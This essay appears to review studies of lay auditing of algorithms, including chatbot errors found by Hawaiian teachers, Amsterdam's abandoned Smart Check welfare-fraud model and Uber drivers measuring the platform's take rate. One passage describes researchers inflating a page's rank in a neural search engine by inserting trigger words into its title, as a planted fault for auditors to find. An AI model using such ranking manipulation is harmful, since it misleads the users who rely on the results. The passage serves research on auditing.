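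Lam's team chose Perspective partly because experts had already audited it. Seventeen people without technical training, working separately, found the same sorts of problems as the experts, as well as new ones. For example, Perspective penalized reclaimed slurs. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether.

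IndieLabel lets one person turn a complaint into evidence of a pattern. But that evidence consists largely of the tool's predictions of her opinions, and on the chart a wrong prediction looks the same as a fault in Perspective. She has to read the examples to tell the two apart.

### Faults that take local knowledge to see

Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers there use chatbots to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers from two elementary schools. The teachers described problems they had encountered, examined material that ChatGPT and Gemini had produced, and sketched tools to help them check it.

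One teacher had caught ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about Maui, which matters because state standards require pupils to learn such stories. Others had seen Hawaiian phrases that no one would use in a letter. A picture of a "modern classroom in Hawai'i" looked to them like one from the 1980s and showed only Polynesian children, although one teacher thought about 30 percent of the pupils at her school were white. They also examined a math puzzle for Honolulu fifth-graders about picking pineapples, a fruit that many Hawaiians associate with plantations and colonization. The article reports objections only to the fruit, but the puzzle as printed also has no whole-number answer, because one child would have picked 4.8 pineapples.

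Not every teacher could see these faults. In one workshop, some teachers saw nothing wrong with the pineapples, and the group had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not tell that a chatbot had drawn it wrongly. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop said that newcomers from the mainland would use such material without questioning it. An audit that recruited "teachers in Hawai'i" could easily have missed the people with the knowledge to find these faults.

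The researchers chose the chatbot examples after two rounds of feedback from local educators, so it is unsurprising that teachers found fault with them. The errors that teachers remembered from their own work are better evidence. No outside expert checked either set of errors, and it is unclear how anyone would check some of this material, because versions of a story or proverb differ between practitioners. For that reason, some teachers wanted a tool that would name the author of a source and the author's own teacher.

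Users also know what they were trying to do, which a transcript may not show. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets users submit a ChatGPT conversation with its purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. Over two weeks, 26 college students submitted 194 usable conversations. The average rating was 4.19, but the student's note or rating indicated a failure in 45 conversations, or 23 percent. Conversations in which the student had to ask again failed 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent of single exchanges. One student asked 16 follow-up questions, rated the conversation 4, and noted that about a tenth of what ChatGPT told her was inaccurate.

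These figures do not measure how often ChatGPT fails, because students chose which conversations to submit. They also leave out errors the students didn't notice. Ojewale and colleagues counted only seven conversations in which the main problem was a factual error, and regard that as a minimum. More generally, *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that user audits rely on people reporting bad experiences and can miss harms that arise from the way someone uses a personalized system.

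### A fault that researchers planted

Studies like these cannot show how many faults people missed, because nobody knows how many there were. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by planting a fault in a search engine they had built for Wikipedia. They recruited 21 people through posters and mailing lists on a university campus and paid them £40 each to audit it.

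Participants first searched for "famous doctor" using an old method that matches words, and then using a neural model that responds to meaning. Search engineers often grade such results with a measure called NDCG:

NDCG = [sum of relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] ÷ [the same sum for the best possible order]

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the result in position i, and the logarithm gives less weight to results further down the page. The old method scored 0.09 and the neural model scored 1, the maximum. But participants noticed that the famous doctors the neural model returned were mostly European men. NDCG cannot measure this because the only information about the doctors in the formula is their relevance.

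Experts have other measures for this kind of skew, and the researchers took their copy of Wikipedia from a competition on fair ranking, so it would be too strong to say that experts had missed the problem. Participants also had a hint, because they began each workshop by looking at the results of a search for "chemist", which included few women or people from ethnic minorities.

For the last task, participants searched for "Tylenol", a painkiller, and saw five results from the neural model, including a biography of a woman named Helen Keaney that normally ranked 17th. The researchers had raised its rank by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary, which exploits a known weakness in the model. Participants largely accepted the list as genuine. They grew suspicious only after the facilitators asked them several times to look harder at individual results, and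 even then one group wondered whether the AI had made the text up.

Rezk and colleagues think people trusted the model because it had done well earlier. That is plausible, but every participant had seen the good results first, so the study cannot show whether people missed the fault because they trusted the model too much or because the task was hard. The fault may have been hard to spot because Tylenol is an American brand that people in Britain may not know well, and because the summary listed it among products Keaney had advertised, which made her page seem less out of place. No experts attempted the task, and they might have missed the fault too.

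Still, these people knew they were auditing and had only five results to check. They caught the kind of fault they had just been shown and missed one that nobody had mentioned. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues complain that ordinary audits find only what the auditors thought to test, and this seems to be true of lay auditors as well. Whoever writes a workshop's introduction therefore has a lot of influence over its findings.

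### Judging a system from a description

People cannot usually try out the systems governments use on them, so some researchers give them descriptions instead. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) recruited 110 people from an online research platform to assess 13 public-sector systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. The descriptions drew on real government uses, but none was of a live system. Each person reviewed up to three systems, rated how risky a mistake would be, and picked from a list the groups each system might harm. The researchers had made their own ratings and lists for comparison.

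In 81.5 percent of responses, people picked at least one group that the researchers expected. This is an easy test, since anyone who ticks several boxes is likely to get one right. On average, people found 51.6 percent of the expected groups. They usually recognized when race or national origin mattered, but they identified age only 43 percent of the time and parental status only 29 percent of the time.

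Participants' risk ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each step up the researchers' five-point severity scale, so the most severe system would score about half a point higher than the mildest. This comparison assumes that the researchers were right. A participant who ticked "veterans" where the researchers had not may have been guessing, or may have known something the researchers didn't.

Participants' general opinions about fairness are hard to use as a standard for an audit. Ninety percent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being. But 49.5 percent agreed that an algorithm should pursue only its main goals and ignore those needs, so at least 39 percent must have agreed with both.

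Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, worked with people closer to the systems. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), the 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents, and the study involved two AI systems. The health service already uses the first, SPARRA, to predict which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, a prototype, analyses young children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

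Participants readily thought of problems, including some that the developers did not seem to have considered and some missing from published lists of AI harms. They found it much harder to say how to measure these problems, though step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures helped. They wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and disliked having to choose between "pass" and "fail".

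The difficulty with measurement matters because people need evidence to show that a suspected harm is real. A patient might suspect that a model like SPARRA overlooks people who avoid doctors, but she would need records of predictions and hospital admissions to establish it. Affected people can sometimes collect the records themselves, as Uber drivers did with their pay, but a hospital patient can't see what the model predicted for everyone else.

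For *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop that was sometimes closer to expert review than to lay auditing. The 16 participants were queer people with technical backgrounds who were attending an AI conference. Each group of four spent 30 minutes on one kind of system, using a worksheet that listed types of harm and stages of development. The group examining software that removes "sexually explicit" images asked who had defined the term and whose norms the definition reflected. All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have produced some of this agreement. They also acknowledge that without a technical audit of the same systems, they cannot show that the participants found anything such an audit would have missed.

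### How strong the evidence is

| Study | System | Participants | What the findings were checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI on IndieLabel | In use | People without technical training | Earlier expert audits |
| Zhao and colleagues | In use | Teachers, most of whom used chatbots | Teachers' own knowledge |
| Ojewale and colleagues | In use | Students who used ChatGPT | Students' own reports |
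| Rezk and colleagues | Built for the study | Campus volunteers | One planted fault |
| Jackson and colleagues | Described on paper | Online workers standing in for affected people | The researchers' own judgments |
| Di Campli San Vito and colleagues | One in use, one prototype | Patient representatives, teachers and parents | Published lists of harms |
| Pranav and colleagues | Described on paper | Queer people with AI expertise | Published research on similar harms |

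None of these studies reports that an owner changed a system because of what participants found, and some had no outside owner to persuade. None recruited people whom a government model had already singled out, like Pepita Ceelie in Rotterdam. The patient representatives who examined SPARRA were the closest to this group.

Lay auditing has the strongest support for faults that someone with the right knowledge can recognize in a single output, such as a garbled story or a harmless comment marked as toxic. Wrongful flagging is different, because nobody could tell from Ceelie's case alone whether the model was unfair to women.

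### Experience as evidence, and participation as cover

Supporters of lay auditing regard experience as a kind of expertise. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) sets out the argument that people who use a system every day come across failures that experts overlook, especially in situations nobody thought to test. The Hawaiian teachers are a good example. Supporters also argue that what counts as harm is partly a question of values, which technical skill cannot settle.

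Researchers disagree about whose experience should count. Jackson and colleagues found no link between how risky people thought a system was and their gender, income or minority status. They conclude that audits should focus more on getting people to deliberate together than on matching the makeup of the population. Zhao and colleagues want the people closest to a culture to have more say in judging how AI portrays it. The evidence from Hawai'i is more convincing than Jackson's because it concerns actual errors that some people could see and others couldn't. Jackson's participants rated general descriptions, which gave them little chance to use what they knew from experience. But inside knowledge matters less in deciding how much wrongful suspicion a city should tolerate, and Jackson's advice makes more sense there.

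Relying on the people who know most also gives them more work. Zhao and colleagues warn against leaving audits to the marginalized members of a community, and some teachers in their study already felt they had to double-check everything produced by tools sold as time-savers. The teachers each got a $40 gift card for an hour, while the students testing MonitrLLM filed about eight reports each and were entered in a raffle for six $50 gift cards, worth about $12 per student on average. These terms may be acceptable in a small research project, but a company that relied on them would be paying very little for product testing.

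Recruitment and screening also affected who took part in these studies. The teachers volunteered to stay after school, Rezk's participants had to express an interest in AI or search, and Jackson's study excluded anyone who failed a short quiz about biased AI. People with two jobs or a strong dislike of AI are probably scarce in all three groups.

The most serious objection is that a company or agency can use participation as cover. In the survey reported in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32 percent of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 percent had involved such people. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes or usability. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of 80 research papers, also found that most projects consulted people about details but did not let them make the key decisions.

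The Glasgow workshops are part of PHAWM, a £3.5 million project involving seven British universities and 28 partner organizations. The project released a free auditing tool in February 2026. University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) explains that whoever starts the audit describes the system, invites the participants, collects their verdicts and decides what to do about them. Communities can use the tool too, but they would need the deployer's help to describe a system they can't inspect. A deployer who starts the audit could invite people likely to approve, much as neighborhood heads in Java seem to have done with the comment forms.

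Patrizia Di Campli San Vito, who worked on both the Glasgow workshops and the search study, has called participatory auditing "a potential new selling point for AI", because a diverse group of people would have vetted the product from the start. The search study is a reason for caution about such a label, because its participants were diverse in age and occupation but would have approved a manipulated list if the facilitators had not prompted them. Rezk and colleagues themselves warn of an "illusion of accountability" when people can see what is wrong with a system but have no way to get it corrected.

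Participation can also help people inside a company who want to fix problems. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners who had involved users in audits. Three had done so on their own initiative, to strengthen their case for addressing fairness problems. An engineer in that position has little use for a reassuring result, so the same workshop that one firm uses to deflect criticism could help employees at another push for fixes.

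Zhao and colleagues suggest judging an audit by what the community gets from it. The teachers they studied rarely talked about improving ChatGPT. They wanted to know whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use a chatbot at all, and they could act on the answer the same day. A welfare recipient, however, can't opt out of being scored by a fraud model. Before she spends time auditing it, she has good reason to ask the city to commit to publishing her findings and responding to them.

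## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and the council of benefit recipients

Amsterdam did much of what critics of welfare algorithms recommend. It built its own model, left out gender and nationality, tested it for bias, and showed the plan to a council of benefit recipients before using the model on anyone. The council advised the city to stop, but the city removed some of the variables the council had criticized and went ahead. It abandoned the model twenty months later, after a disappointing pilot.

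### How Smart Check worked

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the excess. The city projected that the model would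 keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

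Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn the same bias. The training cases were also unusual because the city had labeled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted the label was open to interpretation.

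### The council's objections

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and advised the city on work and benefits. City staff presented Smart Check to it in the fall of 2021. Earlier that year, the national government had resigned over a scandal in which the authorities used an algorithm to pick out suspects and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the 1970s, recalls that everyone distrusted the plan from the start. Two more meetings did not persuade the members.

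In March 2022 the Participation Council formally advised the city to stop the project. The city's summary on Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of risk, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Dutch lawyers are still arguing about a version of that last point. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) uses Smart Check as a case study in whether public bodies need a specific law before they profile people.

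The members based their objection about proportion on their statement that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, even a good screening method mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a method catches 80 percent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the others. Of 1,000 applications, it flags 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and about 49 of the 970 honest ones, so two thirds of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to screening by caseworkers.

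In response, the city cut the number of variables and removed those it thought might introduce bias, including age, but it continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. The council was the only body that objected, and the only one that included benefit recipients. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubts that the council's members would ever have agreed, because they felt so strongly about the benefit system. He may be right, since they had been asked to help improve a model and replied that the city should not have one.

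### Four ways to count a wrong suspicion

Anyone who reads a list of inputs can object to the use of age, but the list could not show which groups the finished model would wrongly flag. To find out, the city ran the first version in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

The city also had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports compares four measures, using the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

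| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing wrong among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The rates in the table are far above the 7 percent that caseworkers flagged, so they are useful for comparing the measures but not for estimating how many people the city would have investigated. The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

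The city chose the second measure, in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice limits what else can be equal, because for any group:

P(wrongly flagged) = P(flagged) × P(nothing wrong | flagged)

If the model flags one group more often than another, it can't wrongly flag the same share of each group and also be equally accurate when it flags people from either group. To wrongly flag equal shares, its flags must be more accurate for the group it flags more. No calculation can settle whether unequal shares of wrongly flagged people are worse than unequal accuracy. Benefit recipients are at least as well placed as statisticians to judge that, because they know what an investigation is like.

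By the city's measure, the first model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as Westerners. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they adopt a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, roughly the opposite pattern.

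### Reweighting

Removing nationality from the model's inputs had not removed the bias, because other inputs can vary with nationality. The city tried reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others in training. Among the training cases labeled worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants. It did the reverse among the cases with nothing wrong.

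Suppose the training data hold 100 cases from each group, and investigators found problems in 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones. Counting each non-Western problem case as 50/60, or about 0.83, and each non-Western clean case as 50/40, or 1.25, brings both totals to 50. Swapping the two weights does the same for the Western cases. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts a problem, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs correlated with nationality.

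When the city tested the reweighted model on the earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents with nothing wrong in their applications were at an even greater disadvantage than before, and that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken had widened.

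Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, objected to the whole approach. He wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular postcode. Each group is smaller than the last, so unfairness towards it is harder to detect.

### The pilot

The city was more confident. In its internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot. Between April and August 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the applicants.

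| Stage | Whom the process wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, tested on earlier applications | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, tested on earlier applications | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

In the pilot, the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not checked.

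The city's summary is milder and describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. That description is defensible for the gap between women and men. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. With 1,600 applications, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Lighthouse Reports calls the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants substantial, so chance may be a weaker explanation there. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction.

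The city and Lighthouse Reports also disagree about whether the model did better than the caseworkers. The city wrote in its summary that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but gave no figures. Lighthouse Reports, which had the pilot's totals, found that investigations increased and were hardly any more likely to find a problem. It suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because problems were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced needless investigations, though not necessarily the bias.

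The journalists' account is the better supported of the two. Still, neither side had an ideal comparison. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it with the caseworkers' earlier performance but not with what they would have done with the same applications. A resident can't learn what happened from the government register. Its entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, and gives no results.

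### Who stopped it

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended that the city end the project, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop it. The project's staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council agreed with his decision the following April.

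Groot Wassink's official reason was that the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model that had shown enormous bias in its pilot, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. So the alderman stopped Smart Check, and he based his decision on the test results. De Zwart's recommendation may have helped, but it came after the pilot had ended, and its influence can't be separated from that of the results.

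The city continued the project for twenty months after the Participation Council advised ending it. The members' objections may have made the project harder to defend once the results were bad, though none of the published accounts shows that Groot Wassink relied on them. The city concludes in its summary that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the development phase. That is fair with regard to the choice of variables, but it is an odd description of a group that opposed the project and then stopped taking part.

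The case met most of the five conditions drawn from the trials. The members knew what data the model used, although they depended on the city to measure its bias. A single organization had built the model, would run it, and could change it at any time. The members already met as a group. They lacked leverage, however, because the city had only consulted them. Even elected politicians had little say at first. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and felt that the city was informing her rather than asking her.

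### Back to the caseworkers

Ending the pilot returned the first screening to caseworkers, whom the city had found in its own analysis to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, points out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to them too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

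This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the city removed a source of discrimination by ending the pilot. It is a weaker argument for keeping Smart Check, which in the pilot was biased against the same two groups and did not clearly find more errors. It also doesn't show that the Participation Council contradicted itself, since Van der Vliet says she and her colleagues had always called the existing process discriminatory. They wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the endless paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. The city instead spent an estimated €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

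Complaints would probably never have exposed the caseworkers' bias, because a woman whom a caseworker wrongly suspects has no way to know how he treats men. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter from 2024, Groot Wassink reports 301 complaints in three years about how the city's work and benefits staff had treated people. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject descriptions.

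The same letter says the city cannot prevent bias altogether, because every person has some. It also describes a planned pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This is sensible, because random checks can show whether staff suspect some groups more than the facts justify. But by mid-2025 the city had postponed its promised report on human bias several times.

An agency can easily fail to act on a finding about its staff if no one else knows about it. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the national benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The board had had the analysis for about ten months when journalists revealed it and the minister called for an investigation.

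The Participation Council can no longer press Amsterdam for its report, because the city council abolished it on January 24, 2024, three months before the city council's final vote on Smart Check. The official decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. In it, the city promises a new system and, in the meantime, consultation with organizations that represent recipients. The members' view of such models still has support. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, according to Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*.

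Few groups of affected people will find conditions this favorable. When the journalists requested documents, code and data in early 2023, the city complied immediately. It later returned totals from their tests for eight demographic splits, before and after reweighting. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but they found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The city had also built the model itself, so no vendor could block access. In-house development is far from universal, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) describes the algorithms that Dutch public bodies buy from outside as a blind spot.

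## Drivers who measured Uber's pay algorithm

Amsterdam gave journalists its code and data when they asked, but Uber's drivers have had to work out how the company pays them from records of their own trips. Uber's software matches drivers with passengers and sets both what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. Uber is both vendor and deployer, so it could clearly change the pay. But drivers often can't see what the passenger paid, and a driver who has a bad week can't tell whether she was unlucky or the software had changed. Groups of drivers in Colorado and Britain pooled their records to find out.

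### Choosing a question drivers could answer

In 2023 a Colorado drivers' union failed to get a bill on transparency in rideshare work through the state legislature. Some of its organizers thought that legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. That June, researchers with a grant for community-led audits offered to help. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that the union and the researchers built and how they decided what it should measure.

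The drivers were interested in fairness, and many of their stories were about bonuses. They suspected that companies made misleading bonus offers and then kept drivers from meeting the conditions. To check this, drivers would have had to screenshot each offer before it expired, usually within 15 to 30 seconds and often while driving. That was too much work, and it could have caused an accident.

In late July an organizer suggested looking at the take rate, the share of a passenger's fare that the company keeps. Passengers had been telling drivers what they paid, which was more than the drivers expected. Several drivers had calmed angry passengers by showing them how little of the fare the drivers got. The take rate covers only one part of fairness, but calculating it requires just two figures per trip.

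The researchers first proposed putting a flyer with a QR code in each car. Passengers would scan the code and enter what they had paid, and the researchers would match each entry to the driver's record by its time. Drivers immediately saw that displaying the flyer would put their income at risk. A company can shut a driver out of its app after passengers complain, which the industry calls deactivation, and its terms forbid drivers from advertising for outsiders.

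The researchers dropped the idea and turned to Argyle, a company whose software retrieves pay records for people without a conventional employer. A driver logs in to her Uber account through Argyle, which downloads her trip history, including what each passenger paid. To check the figures, one researcher ordered rides from another who drove for Uber, and they compared the passenger's price and the driver's pay with Argyle's records. They left out Uber's rival Lyft because Argyle's Lyft records did not show what passengers paid.

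This was safer than questioning passengers, but drivers had to trust another company with their data. Uber could still use a subpoena to find out who had taken part.

### What share does Uber keep?

FairFare calculates the take rate for each trip as:

take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tip) × 100

Auditors can average Uber's take rate in two ways. Suppose one passenger pays $10 and the driver gets $8, while another pays $40 and the driver gets $20. Ignoring tips and other charges, Uber keeps 20 percent of the first fare and 50 percent of the second, so the average take rate is 35 percent. But Uber keeps $22 of the $50 that the passengers paid, a pooled rate of 44 percent. The pooled rate is higher because it weights each trip by its fare instead of counting all trips equally. The two rates can differ substantially when a company keeps a larger share of expensive fares, so auditors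 have to state which one they use.

The union recruited 45 drivers through its email list, its WhatsApp group and visits to the airport. Over the project's 18 months, the drivers contributed records of 76,625 trips, some dating back to 2017. On average, the passenger paid $24.71 per trip, Uber charged $7.44 in fees, and the driver earned $13.60 plus a $2.82 tip. Calacci and colleagues report a take rate of 30 percent but do not explain how they averaged it. If the passenger's price includes the tip, as their formula implies, Uber's average fee was 34 percent of the average price before the tip.

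They also removed trips with a negative take rate, where Uber lost money, for example by discounting the passenger's fare. Including them would have lowered the average.

Some of the results did not support the union's case. Surveyed drivers guessed that Uber kept 55 percent of their fares. It kept 33 percent, which was still well above the 21 percent they considered fair. Uber's share also fell from a peak of about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022 to about 24 percent in 2024. Calacci and colleagues believe that Uber introduced algorithmic pay in many American markets in early 2022. If Colorado was one of them, Uber's share fell after the change. But Uber does not publish the dates for each region, so the researchers could not compare pay before and after it.

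Uber appeared to keep a larger share when high demand pushed up prices. Its most common take rate was 39 percent on those trips and 27 percent on others. There is only weak support for a similar claim by Calacci and colleagues about airport trips, because the most common rate was about one percentage point higher on those trips but the average rate was slightly lower than for all trips.

### Asking Uber for the records

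British drivers could get their records from Uber itself. UK and EU data protection law lets people request a copy of the data an organization holds about them, a right separate from the right to an explanation of an automated decision. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, makes these requests for drivers who authorize it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the responses for 258 drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

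Getting the data was difficult despite the law. Binns and colleagues report that Worker Info Exchange had to press platforms to respond, often with complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Calacci and colleagues also describe platforms failing to comply with the group's requests, and drivers having little legal recourse when this happened.

The files were hard to use. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with no trip number to link payments to journeys, so the researchers matched them by time. In February 2022, the column that had held passenger fares began to show something else, and the commission charges disappeared. Uber was changing its payment terms at the time, after losing a case in the UK Supreme Court, so this may not have been an attempt to hide anything. The fares reappeared a year later, but the researchers could not calculate take rates for the months in between.

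Drivers helped decide what to do with the data. At a workshop with 15 of them, one recalled earning £32 from a trip for which the passenger had paid £64. Others wanted to know how long they waited for work, or suspected that the app offered them fewer jobs after they turned some down. The researchers added waiting times to the audit, along with the question of whether declining jobs led to fewer offers.

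They also had to decide what counted as work. Uber pays drivers from the moment they accept a job until they drop off the passenger. In the 2021 case, the Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that drivers are also working while they are logged in and ready to accept a trip. Binns and colleagues therefore calculated hourly pay both ways.

### Before and after dynamic pricing

Uber used to set British fares by distance and time, and kept a fixed 20 percent, later 25 percent, of each fare. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and extended it to the whole country by that summer. The software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

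The table shows what changed for the drivers in the study. The pay figures compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract costs such as fuel. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
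| Driver's hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's hourly pay, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The mean stayed the same while the median rose because Uber now takes very little on some trips, and even loses money on a few, which pulls the mean down. On other trips it takes more than half the fare. It also tends to keep a larger share of expensive fares, so it can collect more money overall without changing its average take rate, as in the example of the $10 and $40 trips. Inflation may also explain part of the rise in the last row, since Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting those figures for it.

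Hourly pay fell by 14 percent when the researchers counted waiting time, but by only 3 percent when they did not, so most of the loss came from longer waits between jobs. Drivers at the workshop blamed Uber for signing up too many new drivers, and pointed out that an idle driver costs the company nothing. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and the other 21 earned more.

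Dynamic pricing may not have caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time, and the researchers had no comparison group of similar drivers without dynamic pricing. They acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting. Their evidence on the take rate is stronger, because Uber itself replaced a fixed share with one that varies from trip to trip.

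Their claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker. They trained models on one year's trips and tested how well each predicted pay in later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The model trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, far worse than that. But the model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, and the one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 for 2024, so some old patterns still predicted pay well. The 2022 model may have failed partly because Uber changed its records in February 2022. The model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could also learn the new patterns.

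### Uber's reply and the limits of volunteers

Uber had responded to similar complaints before the study appeared. After media reports that it kept as much as 47 percent of some fares, a spokesman said this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's take rate had been stable for years. The unchanged mean in the Oxford study supports him, but it is also compatible with the drivers' complaint that they didn't know what Uber would keep from any given trip.

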